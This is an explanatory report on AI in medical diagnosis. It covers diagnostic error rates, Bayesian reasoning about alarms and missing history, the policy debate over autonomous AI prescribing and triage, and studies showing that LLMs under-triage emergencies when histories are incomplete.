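# Using AI safely in medical diagnosis: escalation to clinicians, misdiagnosis and the limits of symptom-based advice

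## How a diagnosis is made and where AI tools come in

Medical diagnosis means finding out which disease or condition explains what is wrong with a person. For most of history clinicians did this by talking to patients and examining them, and later by ordering tests. Now some programs suggest possible conditions from a list of symptoms, and others read scans. Since late 2022 people have also been able to describe an illness on their phones to a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. We need to know what diagnosis involves and how well people do it to judge whether such advice is safe.

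### From complaint to decision

A consultation usually starts with the patient describing a problem, such as a red and swollen leg. The clinician takes a history (when it began, what else has changed, past illnesses, current medicines) and then examines the patient. From the findings, the clinician draws up a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that could explain them. The clinician then orders tests to distinguish between these conditions, revises the list, and decides whether to treat, refer, test again or wait. The steps rarely follow this order exactly, and a diagnosis often changes after treatment has begun.

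Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, describe a diagnostic error in a Swiss hospital network. A patient arrived with fever, a racing heart, fast breathing and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and started antibiotics. A blood test then suggested a clot. An ultrasound found none in the leg, and an iodine allergy ruled out the usual scan of the lungs, so the team gave blood thinners as a precaution. When the patient's blood pressure fell overnight, they suspected a clot in the lungs. They recognised necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin, only after seeing spreading skin changes and pain out of proportion to the visible illness. The patient had emergency surgery the next morning. Reviewers of the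 record concluded that the team had misread an examination finding and given too much weight to a competing diagnosis.

Necrotising fasciitis is a *must-not-miss diagnosis*, an often uncommon condition that can kill or disable if treatment is delayed. Clinicians keep such conditions on the list of possible diagnoses even when something milder is more likely. A *red flag* is a symptom or fact that should prompt urgent assessment because delay can kill or disable. For example, a headache that reaches full force within seconds is a red flag because it can mean bleeding around the brain, although many people with such a headache have nothing dangerous.

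*Triage* means deciding how urgently, and where, a patient should be seen. Unlike diagnosis, it can often be done without naming the disease. A nurse who hears about crushing chest pain sends the caller to an emergency department without settling whether the cause is a heart attack, a clot in the lungs or a torn aorta. A correct diagnosis may also leave the urgency unsettled, since some people with pneumonia need tablets at home and others need intensive care. A system can therefore be good at diagnosis and poor at triage, and a test of one skill is weak evidence about the other. *Under-triage* is advice less urgent than the case needs, such as telling someone with a stroke to book an appointment for next week. *Over-triage* is advice that is too urgent, such as sending someone with an ordinary tension headache to hospital by ambulance.

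### What a positive result is worth

Doctors describe a test's accuracy with two numbers, which also apply to a symptom question or a chatbot's warning. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom the test detects. A test for appendicitis with 90% sensitivity detects 90 of every 100 people who have it. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition who get a negative result. If the same test has 90% specificity, it gives a negative result to 90 of every 100 people whose pain has another cause.

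Neither number gives a patient the chance of being ill after a positive result. That also depends on the *base rate*, meaning how common the condition is among the people being assessed. Heart attacks, for example, are much commoner among 70-year-olds who call an ambulance for chest pain than among 20-year-olds who type "chest pain" into a phone. If *p* is the base rate, then

probability of disease after a positive result = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

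Suppose 1 person in 100 has the condition, and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and the test catches 9 of them, but it also flags 99 of the 990 who are well. Only 9 of the 108 positives, about 8%, are correct. In a clinic where 20 people in 100 have the condition, about 69% of the same test's positives are correct. So a tool that works well on hospital patients may raise mostly false alarms when the general public uses it at home.

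Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but more real cases are missed. Medicine has always accepted some misses. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) note in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* that earlier studies of heart attack and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) treated a miss rate under 2% as acceptable, because the extra tests needed to lower it further also cause harm. They also cite efforts to catch more spinal abscesses, which increased testing without making diagnosis more accurate.

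### How often clinicians are wrong

To tell whether an AI system is safer or more dangerous than a doctor, we need a human error rate for comparison, but there is no single agreed rate. Most recent studies count missed opportunities, meaning cases where the evidence available at the time would have allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis. They don't count it as an error when nobody could have recognised the disease at that visit.

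In general practice, Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, had pairs of GPs review 2,057 consultations from 21 English practices, dating from 2013 and 2014. The reviewers agreed on a possible, likely or certain missed opportunity in 89 of them, or 4.3%, and judged that 37% of these had caused moderate to severe avoidable harm. The 4.3% figure is uncertain because, when working alone, both reviewers flagged only 35 of the 207 consultations that at least one of them flagged, and they reached most of their agreement by discussing the cases. About half of the consultations also involved no new diagnosis. Excluding these roughly doubles the rate, to 8 or 9%, which is probably the fairer comparison for a chatbot that someone consults about a new symptom. Nearly half of the missed opportunities involved a failure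 to follow up or keep track of information over time, which better advice on the day would not have fixed.

Lin and colleagues used a different method for emergency departments. They looked at 302,837 emergency hospitalisations of Americans aged 65 and over between 2016 and 2019 for ten dangerous conditions, such as stroke and heart attack. They then checked how many of these patients an emergency department had seen and sent home in the previous nine days. After subtracting the visits expected by chance, they estimated the rate of potential error at 3.2%, ranging from 2.1% for spontaneous bleeding in the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscess. The errors are called "potential" because nobody read the medical notes. The data also exclude patients who were sent home and never admitted to hospital.

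Rates are higher among people in hospital. Marx and colleagues found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of 347 patients (15%) admitted to Swiss internal medicine wards in 2022, and 43 of the 52 came to some harm. In 40 of them, the doctors had considered the right diagnosis late or not at all. A larger American study, summarised in Medical Xpress' *New research identifies high rates and common causes of diagnostic errors* (2024), found errors in 23% of 2,428 patients, but it included only people who had died or moved to intensive care, among whom more mistakes would be expected.

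Broader estimates of diagnostic error deserve more caution. OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* repeats an estimate that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong, but figures that large for medicine as a whole rely heavily on expert opinion. A report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated 7.4 million misdiagnoses a year in American emergency departments, or 5.7% of visits. Lin and colleagues note that the report extrapolated from four small studies done outside the United States. In a stronger objection from emergency physicians, ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* argued that the true rate is unknown because estimates of harm differ by up to a thousandfold between data sources.

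A reasonable baseline is an error in about 4 to 6% of primary care and emergency visits and about 15% of stays on a general medical ward, with far higher rates for a few diseases that are hard to spot. Serious harm is much rarer. HealthDay's *When The Diagnosis Isn't Right* (2026) puts the risk at under 0.1% per visit. These rates cover all visits, including the easy ones, whereas researchers usually test AI systems on written cases in which every patient has something wrong and many of the cases are difficult. If a chatbot gets 90% of such cases right and a GP errs in 4% of ordinary consultations, those figures don't show which is more accurate. Researchers would have to test both on the same patients to find out.

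### The tools and where they came from

In 1961 Homer Warner and colleagues in Utah published a program that used the probability rule above to diagnose heart defects present from birth. More programs followed in the 1970s. The surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds used the same rule to sort patients with acute abdominal pain into a handful of diagnoses, based on findings that doctors had recorded. MYCIN, at Stanford, applied several hundred if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and suggest antibiotics. INTERNIST-1, at the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to cover most of internal medicine. These programs could perform well in trials, but a doctor had to collect the findings and type them in, and few hospitals wanted to work that way. In the 2010s the same basic idea reached the public as the *symptom checker*, a website or app that asks a set series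 of questions about a person's symptoms and returns possible conditions, a level of urgency, or both. A symptom checker can only give answers its designers put there, which limits it but also makes it fairly easy to inspect.

Over the same decade, developers worked on a second technique. Instead of writing rules, they trained models to find statistical patterns in large collections of health records or medical images with known outcomes. These models usually do one narrow task, such as estimating the probability of sepsis in the next few hours or assessing one kind of scan. LLM chatbots differ from both types of tool because they accept descriptions in any words, can ask their own follow-up questions, and can discuss almost any disease. However, they have no fixed list of outputs to check, and they may give a different answer when the same question is reworded.

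It also matters who reads the output. A clinician can examine the patient and discard an implausible suggestion, but a patient at home may have nothing to check it against. Some tools serve both, such as AI Monshin, a Japanese program that collects the patient's history before the appointment and gives the doctor a list of possible diagnoses. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* (2022) reports on 146 people who went through this process and later had an unplanned hospital stay. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 16 of them, or 11%. Errors were more common when the program's list omitted the final diagnosis (11 of 69) than when it included it (5 of 69). The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if doctors rely on the list.

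Tools also differ in how much they do without a person. Some explain information, such as what a blood result measures. Others make recommendations, by ranking likely conditions or telling someone to go to hospital tonight. A few carry out tasks themselves. In 2018 the US regulator allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives its result without a specialist reading the image. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agents that operate clinical and office software for health organisations, in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

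In practice, it is hard to separate informing from recommending. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue. After a warning from ChatGPT that the symptoms could mean dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, the mother measured her blood pressure and went to hospital. Companies choose such stories because they end well, so this one doesn't show how often the advice is right. It does show a general-purpose chatbot doing triage, although OpenAI executives say that ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosis or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

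### How many people ask

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% used chatbots for health, 25% to look for the cause of symptoms and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor (Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reported a similar 32% over the past year. In a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025, about a quarter of adults had used them for health in the previous 30 days. Of those recent users, 58% had asked about physical symptoms, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026).

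The only worldwide figures come from the companies. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced that US users could connect their medical records to the chatbot, reported that more than 300 million people a week were asking it health questions in July 2026. Fierce Healthcare puts the January figure at 230 million. These counts include questions about diet, exercise and lab results as well as new symptoms, so the number of people seeking a diagnosis must be much smaller.

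About 8 in 10 US adults had gone to a health professional for information in the past year, while 3 in 10 had used AI, according to KFF figures quoted in AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). Some people turn to a chatbot because they have no easy alternative. In the Gallup survey, 27% of recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not afford one. In OpenAI's own data, 7 in 10 health conversations took place outside 8am to 5pm. One Texan told AP that she usually consults ChatGPT before booking an appointment, and said "It'll let me know if something's serious or not."

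## Four views on what AI should be allowed to do

Doctors, companies and officials disagree about whether a chatbot should tell people like that Texan if something is serious. Nearly all accept AI that helps a clinician, but they differ over whether a system may act without one, on which tasks, and how much its makers must prove first. Four positions cover most of the debate, and some people hold parts of more than one.

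### A clinician makes or approves every diagnosis

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for doctors in the United States, wants physicians to oversee every clinical use of AI. In June 2026 its delegates voted that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously, according to *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, reprints an older, more detailed AMA policy. Under that policy, AI should have a human in the loop "with few exceptions", meaning a person who can step in and overrule the system. This person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The more harm a mistake could do, the earlier the physician must get involved.

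One reason is that doctors judge the whole patient. AMA chief executive John Whyte told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, the physician and legal scholar Daniel Aaron describes a patient who comes to renew a prescription and mentions a headache or a rash. A clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused the symptom or something else is wrong. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) adds that a renewal may depend on whether the patient's condition has changed or laboratory tests are overdue.

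The same reasoning applies more strongly to a new symptom, because nobody has made a diagnosis yet. Someone who asks about a cough may not think to mention losing weight, but a doctor who has met them before may notice it. But a program could also ask about weight. The argument is stronger the more clinicians learn from seeing and examining people that good questions would miss.

The AMA's other reason is that if an AI system diagnosed alone, a patient who came to harm would have no professional to hold responsible. A doctor who misses a heart attack may have to explain the decision to the patient, a court or a licensing board, and can lose their licence to practise, which software doesn't have. In August 2026 the AMA backed a proposed statement by Washington state's medical regulator that AI cannot hold a licence to practise medicine. It also backed wording that AI "can inform but cannot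 independently and autonomously" diagnose, as the American Medical Association (2026) reported in an update on state policy.

But the AMA objected to another part of the same proposals, which would make the physician fully responsible for any harm from an AI tool, even if the tool failed or an employer required its use. Whyte argued that doctors who faced blame for faults they had no reason to know about would use AI as little as possible. In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

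The AMA's older policy already calls on developers of autonomous diagnostic systems to accept liability for misdiagnosis and to carry insurance. If courts can hold a company liable for these errors, the law doesn't need a doctor in every case to ensure that patients are compensated, which makes the accountability argument less decisive. It is harder for a company to replace a person who has a professional duty to the patient when the decision is made. Putting a doctor's name on the paperwork doesn't provide such a person either. Utah, for example, has let a start-up, Nolla Health, offer AI-generated acne prescriptions, and HealthDay (2026) reports that each one carries a clinician's name although no person writes it.

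Many people in Britain also want clinicians to keep control. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, collected 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026 for a commission on healthcare AI. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) describes a "strong consensus" that AI should support professionals and not take full responsibility for clinical decisions. Patients expected a clinician to check decisions involving AI, and companies supported such safeguards. The MHRA gives no percentage for this finding, and because people chose whether to respond, the wider public may think differently.

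The same respondents agreed much less about blame. Some would hold the clinician liable, some the hospital or practice that deployed the system, and others the manufacturer. Three-quarters of patients and members of the public thought existing liability law was unfit for AI, while 62% of industry respondents thought it worked in most cases but had gaps.

### AI acts alone on defined tasks

Doctronic, a New York start-up, offers AI consultations and employs doctors who see patients by video. In January 2026 Utah waived some of its rules so that the company's program could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, with doctors checking every renewal at first. In *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, the company's founders, Pavelle and Oskowitz (2026), argue that the program should eventually work alone. They accept that doctors matter for complex diagnoses and changing conditions,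 but they reject a rule that a doctor must review everything, including a repeat prescription of a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) for a stable patient.

Their main argument is about access to care. They write that the average American waits more than three weeks to see a primary care doctor, and that the country will be 120,000 physicians short by 2030. Training more doctors won't close the gap soon, because each takes over a decade. If a doctor has to approve every simple request, patients wait longer and some run out of medicines they need. The founders conclude that people should compare AI with the present system, including the patients who now get no timely care, rather than with a perfect doctor.

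Utah officials make a similar case. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) puts renewals at roughly 80% of all medication activity. According to Straight Arrow News, the department's director, Margaret Busse, has argued that automating renewals could lower costs and give clinicians more time for complex cases, especially in rural areas with too few clinicians.

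It is hard to tell how large the benefit would be. Pavelle and Oskowitz cite 125,000 deaths a year from people not taking their medication, but they give no source for the figure. People also stop taking medicines because of side effects or cost, or because they forget, and faster renewals would do little for them. A shortage of doctors also doesn't show that any particular system is safe. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports on an article in JAMA, the AMA's medical journal, which argued that even if AI helps with shortages, it still needs better regulation.

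Nolla Health bases its argument more on low risk. Its app scans the user's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight topical medicines. Chief executive Luis Wenus says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300, according to HealthDay. Whyte replied that an AI practising alone would have to meet very high standards, as humans do, and that he didn't think it could.

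Both companies started with narrow tasks. A renewal begins with a diagnosis that a doctor has already made, and acne is visible in a photograph. Someone with new stomach pain has neither advantage, so success with renewals would tell us little about how the same program handles a new symptom. Even on a narrow task, a program working alone has to make the medical judgement of whether a case is simple or complex. If a patient renewing a blood pressure drug mentions fainting, for example, the program must recognise that a doctor should take over.

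Some would go much further. In August 2026 the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and others published an opinion article in JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They think AI working alone will probably provide better care than doctors using AI, at least for mental work such as taking a history, listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests. They argued that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who correct it will make the results worse. That would happen if doctors overruled more right answers than wrong ones. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work, and maybe much of it, by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

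Whyte answered, also in Axios, that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. A more specific objection is that a system can beat doctors on average and still miss a rare emergency that most doctors would catch. A doctor who stepped in only when an emergency seemed possible could then improve the results.

### Comparing the advice with what people would otherwise have

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots. In KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR, he calls the advice "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's, but stresses that AI does not replace a doctor. He reasons that care is hard to afford and hard to get, so tests that compare a chatbot with a good physician compare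 it with someone many patients can't see.

The survey and company figures on cost and out-of-hours use fit this argument, although OpenAI, which supplied the out-of-hours figure, has a commercial interest in the comparison. An OpenAI spokesperson also told NPR that one study of ChatGPT's advice on urgency did not represent how people actually use the chatbot.

Wachter is surely right that the alternative matters, but different users have different alternatives. Suppose a share *s* of users would otherwise have seen a doctor, and the rest would have done nothing. Let *G* be the average benefit of the chatbot's advice over doing nothing, and *L* the average loss when it takes the place of a doctor. The chatbot does more good than harm overall if

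(1 − *s*) × *G* > *s* × *L*

If *L* is three times *G*, for example, the chatbot helps on balance only when fewer than a quarter of its users would otherwise have seen a doctor. Many people use a chatbot and then see a doctor as well, and the chatbot may do them no harm. The worrying group is people who would have made an appointment but don't because the chatbot reassured them. The surveys cover why people turn to chatbots, but not how large that group is.

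### Waiting for proof on incomplete histories

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, accept that LLMs know a great deal of medicine and that tools can advise clinicians. But they oppose letting a system triage *undifferentiated* patients, whose problem nobody has yet identified, with little or no clinician involvement. They want developers to show first that the system is safe when patients leave out or play down important facts.

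They illustrate the danger with a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, or that it was the worst of her life, and the tool doesn't ask. It correctly interprets what she reported and suggests a tension headache or migraine. When prompted, it also lists bleeding around the brain, the actual cause, as a possibility. But it advises that she doesn't need a lumbar puncture, a test that can detect such bleeding, and assigns her to routine follow-up, advice that could kill her.

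Sivanathan and colleagues call the missing skill "reasoning from silence". They argue that when a patient's history is thin, a clinician considers more diagnoses, orders tests more readily and asks more questions before deciding. LLMs are trained to predict likely text and to give answers that people like. Neither directly teaches a model that a fact may be missing because nobody asked for it, or that missing a brain bleed is far worse than an unnecessary scan.

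If *M* is the harm from missing a dangerous condition and *F* is the harm from a false alarm, sending the patient for urgent assessment is worthwhile when the probability of the condition is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is about 1%, so the system should escalate a case even when a harmless explanation is 99 times as likely.

The group also argues that most of the evidence in favour of autonomous systems comes from unrepresentative patients. They point to a clinic study of AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, which enrolled only people whom triage staff had already judged not to need emergency care. This precaution was sensible, but it means the study can't show how the system handles emergencies. Other evaluations used scripted actors, or medical histories that clinicians had already written up.

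They propose tests with simulated patients who withhold information, in which the evaluators know the true diagnosis and the right level of urgency. Scores would penalise under-triage heavily but would also penalise unnecessary escalation, since otherwise a system could pass by sending everyone to hospital. Evaluators would have to show that rare and dangerous illnesses are as common among the simulated patients as in real populations, and that results with simulated patients predict results with real people.

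This would take time, and Pavelle and Oskowitz would answer that the delay harms patients without care. The proposal is easiest to apply when a health service wants to replace a triage nurse with a program, because the service can wait. It is less clear how the proposal would work for a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people already consult about symptoms on their own initiative.

### Where they agree

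The disagreement is narrower than the public argument suggests. The American Medical Association (AMA) accepts that patients will ask chatbots about symptoms and has written prompts for them. In one, described in *AMA Unveils Infographic to Help Patients Safely Navigate AI in Healthcare* (2026), the patient asks for common causes and the details that would help tell them apart. The AMA warns people never to use AI in an emergency or rely on it for diagnosis. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor and AI researcher at Harvard, gives similar advice in KIOS, recommending chatbots for use before or after seeing a doctor but not for triaging an emergency.

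But people often ask a chatbot because they don't know whether they have an emergency. The family in Indonesia who blamed sudden vision loss on fatigue would have had no reason to think the warning applied to them.

There is also some agreement that AI should gain authority through evidence. In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for AI that performs clinical functions, based on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" (quoted in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Under the framework, oversight can change as the evidence does. Pavelle and Oskowitz likewise write that Doctronic will have to earn the right to operate autonomously. If the AMA means its principle literally, good enough evidence could change its demand for a physician in the loop, although Whyte's recent comments suggest he doesn't expect that soon.

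Someone could also consistently support Doctronic's renewals and oppose autonomous triage, because Sivanathan and colleagues are concerned with people who have no diagnosis yet. The sharper conflict is over new symptoms, where a company gathering evidence from real use would expose patients to the risk it was trying to measure.

### The facts that divide them

Much of the remaining dispute depends on questions that research can answer. The first is how much symptoms alone reveal. If most of the information needed to tell a dangerous illness from a harmless one comes from examination and tests, the AMA has a strong case, and better chatbots won't fully overcome the problem. A related question is whether a system can detect serious disease in people who lack the textbook signs, because Sivanathan and colleagues expect failures to be concentrated in that group.

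Wachter's comparison depends on how well chatbots judge urgency when ordinary people describe their own symptoms, and on whether the published tests reflect real use. It also depends on how much harm confident mistakes cause. Bad advice can be worse than none if it persuades someone having a heart attack to stay at home when they would otherwise have been worried enough to go to hospital.

Doctronic and the Utah officials care most about whether a system can tell when to hand a case over. The handover also has to work, because a warning doesn't protect the patient if it reaches a clinician too late or not at all. A system that refers too many people will lengthen the queues it was supposed to shorten.

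The AMA and the JAMA article disagree most directly about whether clinicians catch AI's mistakes. If doctors usually approve whatever the system suggests, requiring their approval adds delay and little safety. But if they reliably correct dangerous errors without spoiling many good answers, more patients would die without their review. Even with good answers to these questions, regulators would still have to decide how many missed emergencies to accept in return for quicker access to care. Sivanathan and colleagues, who describe the tests in most detail, don't propose a pass mark.

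## How much symptoms alone can tell

Doctors have long held that most diagnoses come from what the patient says. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, cite estimates from 1975 to 2000 that taking a history provides the basis for 75 to 80% of diagnoses. If so, a chatbot that can only talk can get most of the information a doctor uses, which weakens the AMA's case for a physician in every diagnosis. But those estimates describe doctors who questioned patients in person, and they cover diagnoses in general, most of which are common illnesses. Picking out the one dangerous headache among a hundred harmless ones is harder, and there is a mathematical limit on how well anyone can do it by asking questions.

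### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100,000 people answer a symptom checker's questions about a dangerous condition that 1% of them have, and the checker has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 950 of the 1,000 people who have the condition and misses 50. It also flags 9,900 of the 99,000 people who don't have it. Only 950 of the 10,850 people flagged, or 8.8%, have the condition.

The formula in the first section, known as Bayes' rule, gives the same result. It is easier to use in terms of odds:

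odds after an answer = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often people with the condition give a particular answer than people without it. For an alarm it is 95% ÷ 10%, or 9.5. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 9.5 gives odds of 9.5 to 99, which is again a probability of 8.8%. The likelihood ratio would have to be 99 to make the condition as likely as not.

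Catching more of the ill people would barely increase the share of alarms that are right. If the questions caught all 1,000 and still raised false alarms for 10% of everyone else, 9.2% of alarms would be right. Cutting false alarms works much better, and with 99% specificity about half of the alarms would be right. But such high specificity is hard to reach without missing more real cases, because dangerous and harmless illnesses share symptoms. For example, both migraines and bleeding around the brain can cause severe pain and vomiting.

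Asking more questions also helps less than one might expect. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two answers is valid only if, among people with the same illness, one answer doesn't help predict the other. Someone who says a headache is the worst of their life will often also say it came on suddenly, so the second answer adds less than it would alone.

Reassurance from the same tool looks far more reliable, mostly because the condition is rare. Of the 89,150 people who get no alarm, 50 have the condition, or about 1 in 1,800, but even a tool that reassured everybody would be right 99% of the time.

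### What an examination, a test or a wait adds

An alarm that is usually false can still be useful if a better check follows it. Suppose everyone with an alarm has a blood test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Or suppose they wait two days, by which time 80% of the people without the condition feel better, compared with 10% of those with it. The table shows what happens to the 100,000 users in each case, and all its figures are illustrative.

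| Stage | Have the condition | Don't have it | Chance of having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any questions | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| No alarm | 50 | 89,100 | 0.06% |
| Alarm | 950 | 9,900 | 8.8% |
| Alarm, then a positive test | 855 | 495 | 63% |
| Alarm, then a negative test | 95 | 9,405 | 1% |
| Alarm, then no better after two days | 855 | 1,980 | 30% |
| Alarm, then better after two days | 95 | 7,920 | 1.2% |

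If all 100,000 people had the test without answering any questions, only 15% of the positive results would be right. Positive results are much more reliable after an alarm because the questions have already removed most of the healthy people. An examination can work the same way, by finding signs the patient may not have noticed or thought to report, such as a stiff neck or a rash that doesn't fade under pressure.

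A negative test brings the chance back to 1%, where it started, which may still be too high to ignore for a condition that kills quickly. Waiting gives some of the same information without a test, but it delays care by two days for the 950 people who are ill. That may be acceptable for a sore knee, but someone with meningitis could die in that time.

Breda and colleagues also point out that a symptom assessment captures only one moment, and that some people in their study may have described an illness before its typical signs appeared. A chatbot that suggests a cold on Monday may have made no mistake in reasoning even if the patient has pneumonia by Thursday. To catch the change, it would need to tell the patient what to watch for, or check again.

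Tests on written cases give some idea of how much models depend on evidence beyond the symptoms. *MedClarify* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, became less accurate when researchers hid one kind of information at a time: the symptoms, examination, laboratory results, scans, medical history or social history. A symptom-only chatbot lacks several of these at once, though many of its users have illnesses that need no scan.

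### Early and late in a case

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI models performed at early and late stages of the same cases. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in steps, with questions about the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, where reported failure rates often exceeded 80%.

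To get that number, Rao and colleagues asked the models to choose from a fixed list and counted an answer as a failure unless it included all the correct options and no incorrect ones. A model that found four of five reasonable diagnoses failed, as did one that found all five and added an incorrect sixth. The number has caused some confusion, with Medical Economics reporting that the models "failed to generate an appropriate differential diagnosis" more than 80% of the time.

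Such scoring can turn good performance into a very high failure rate. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, it will get at least one wrong, and so fail the question, about 80% of the time. Average accuracy across all the questions was between 81% and 90% for the 21 models. In the statistical analysis, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the headline failure rate implies.

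Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs "collapse prematurely" onto single answers. The failure rate can't establish this, because it doesn't distinguish models that list too few diagnoses from models that list too many. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off and had no clinicians answer the same questions, so we don't know how doctors would have scored. They ran the tests in 2025, and most of the models are now well out of date. The results still show that models do better when they have more of the evidence, as Bayes' rule would predict for anyone.

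### An unasked question is not a "no"

The calculations so far assume that the patient answers every question. The 41-year-old woman in the example from Sivanathan and colleagues never said that her headache peaked within seconds, because she didn't think to mention it and the tool didn't ask.

Suppose 1% of people with a new headache have bleeding around the brain. Suppose the question "Did the pain reach its worst within seconds?" is as accurate as the questions above, so 95% of people with a bleed say yes and 90% of the others say no. A "yes" raises the chance of a bleed to 8.8%, and a "no" lowers it to about 1 in 1,800. If nobody asks, the chance stays at 1 in 100. A tool that treats the missing answer as a "no" therefore underestimates the chance of a bleed by a factor of about 18.

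If a patient doesn't mention a sudden start, that is some evidence against one, since many people with a sudden, terrible headache would mention it. If half of the people whose headache started suddenly say so unprompted, the chance of a bleed in someone who doesn't is about 1 in 180. That is lower than 1 in 100 but still ten times the risk in someone who is asked and says no. The strength of the evidence also depends on the patient. A talkative person who has described the pain at length without mentioning a sudden start probably didn't have one. The woman in the example is quiet by temperament, so her silence is only weak evidence that the pain came on gradually.

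The same reasoning helps a system choose what to ask. A question is useful if different answers would lead to different advice. Learning that the woman's headache started suddenly could change the advice from routine follow-up to going to an emergency department, whereas learning that it throbs probably wouldn't.

### What models do when the history is thin

Auger and Scott tested this problem directly in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (2026), and Sivanathan and colleagues rely heavily on their results. They simulated 1,000 consultations, spread evenly over 33 causes of headache and facial pain. A scripted doctor asked about up to 40 features, and a small language model wrote the patients' replies in styles that ranged from terse to rambling. They randomly assigned each consultation to contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the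 full history. They gave the transcripts to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, and asked for likely diagnoses, decisions on tests and drugs, and a level of urgency.

With full histories, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini 84.9%. Both models still recognised migraine and tension headache every time when most of the history was missing. Their accuracy fell to 50% or less for several emergencies, including bleeding around the brain and meningitis. Neither model became much more cautious, however:

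| Measure | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Said it was inappropriate to decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Gave an emergency routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

Auger and Scott conclude that when evidence is missing, the models treat disease as absent, whereas a good clinician would become more cautious.

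Some of the rise in unsafe advice has other explanations. The models could only read the transcripts and couldn't ask questions, and the question about urgency had no option to wait for more information. Every transcript also ended with a normal neurological examination, which makes some emergencies less likely. When most of the history is missing, the written description of a brain bleed can be identical to that of a migraine. A system could then catch more bleeds only by sending more people with migraine to hospital. The models could have declined to decide about tests but rarely did, and these points don't excuse that.

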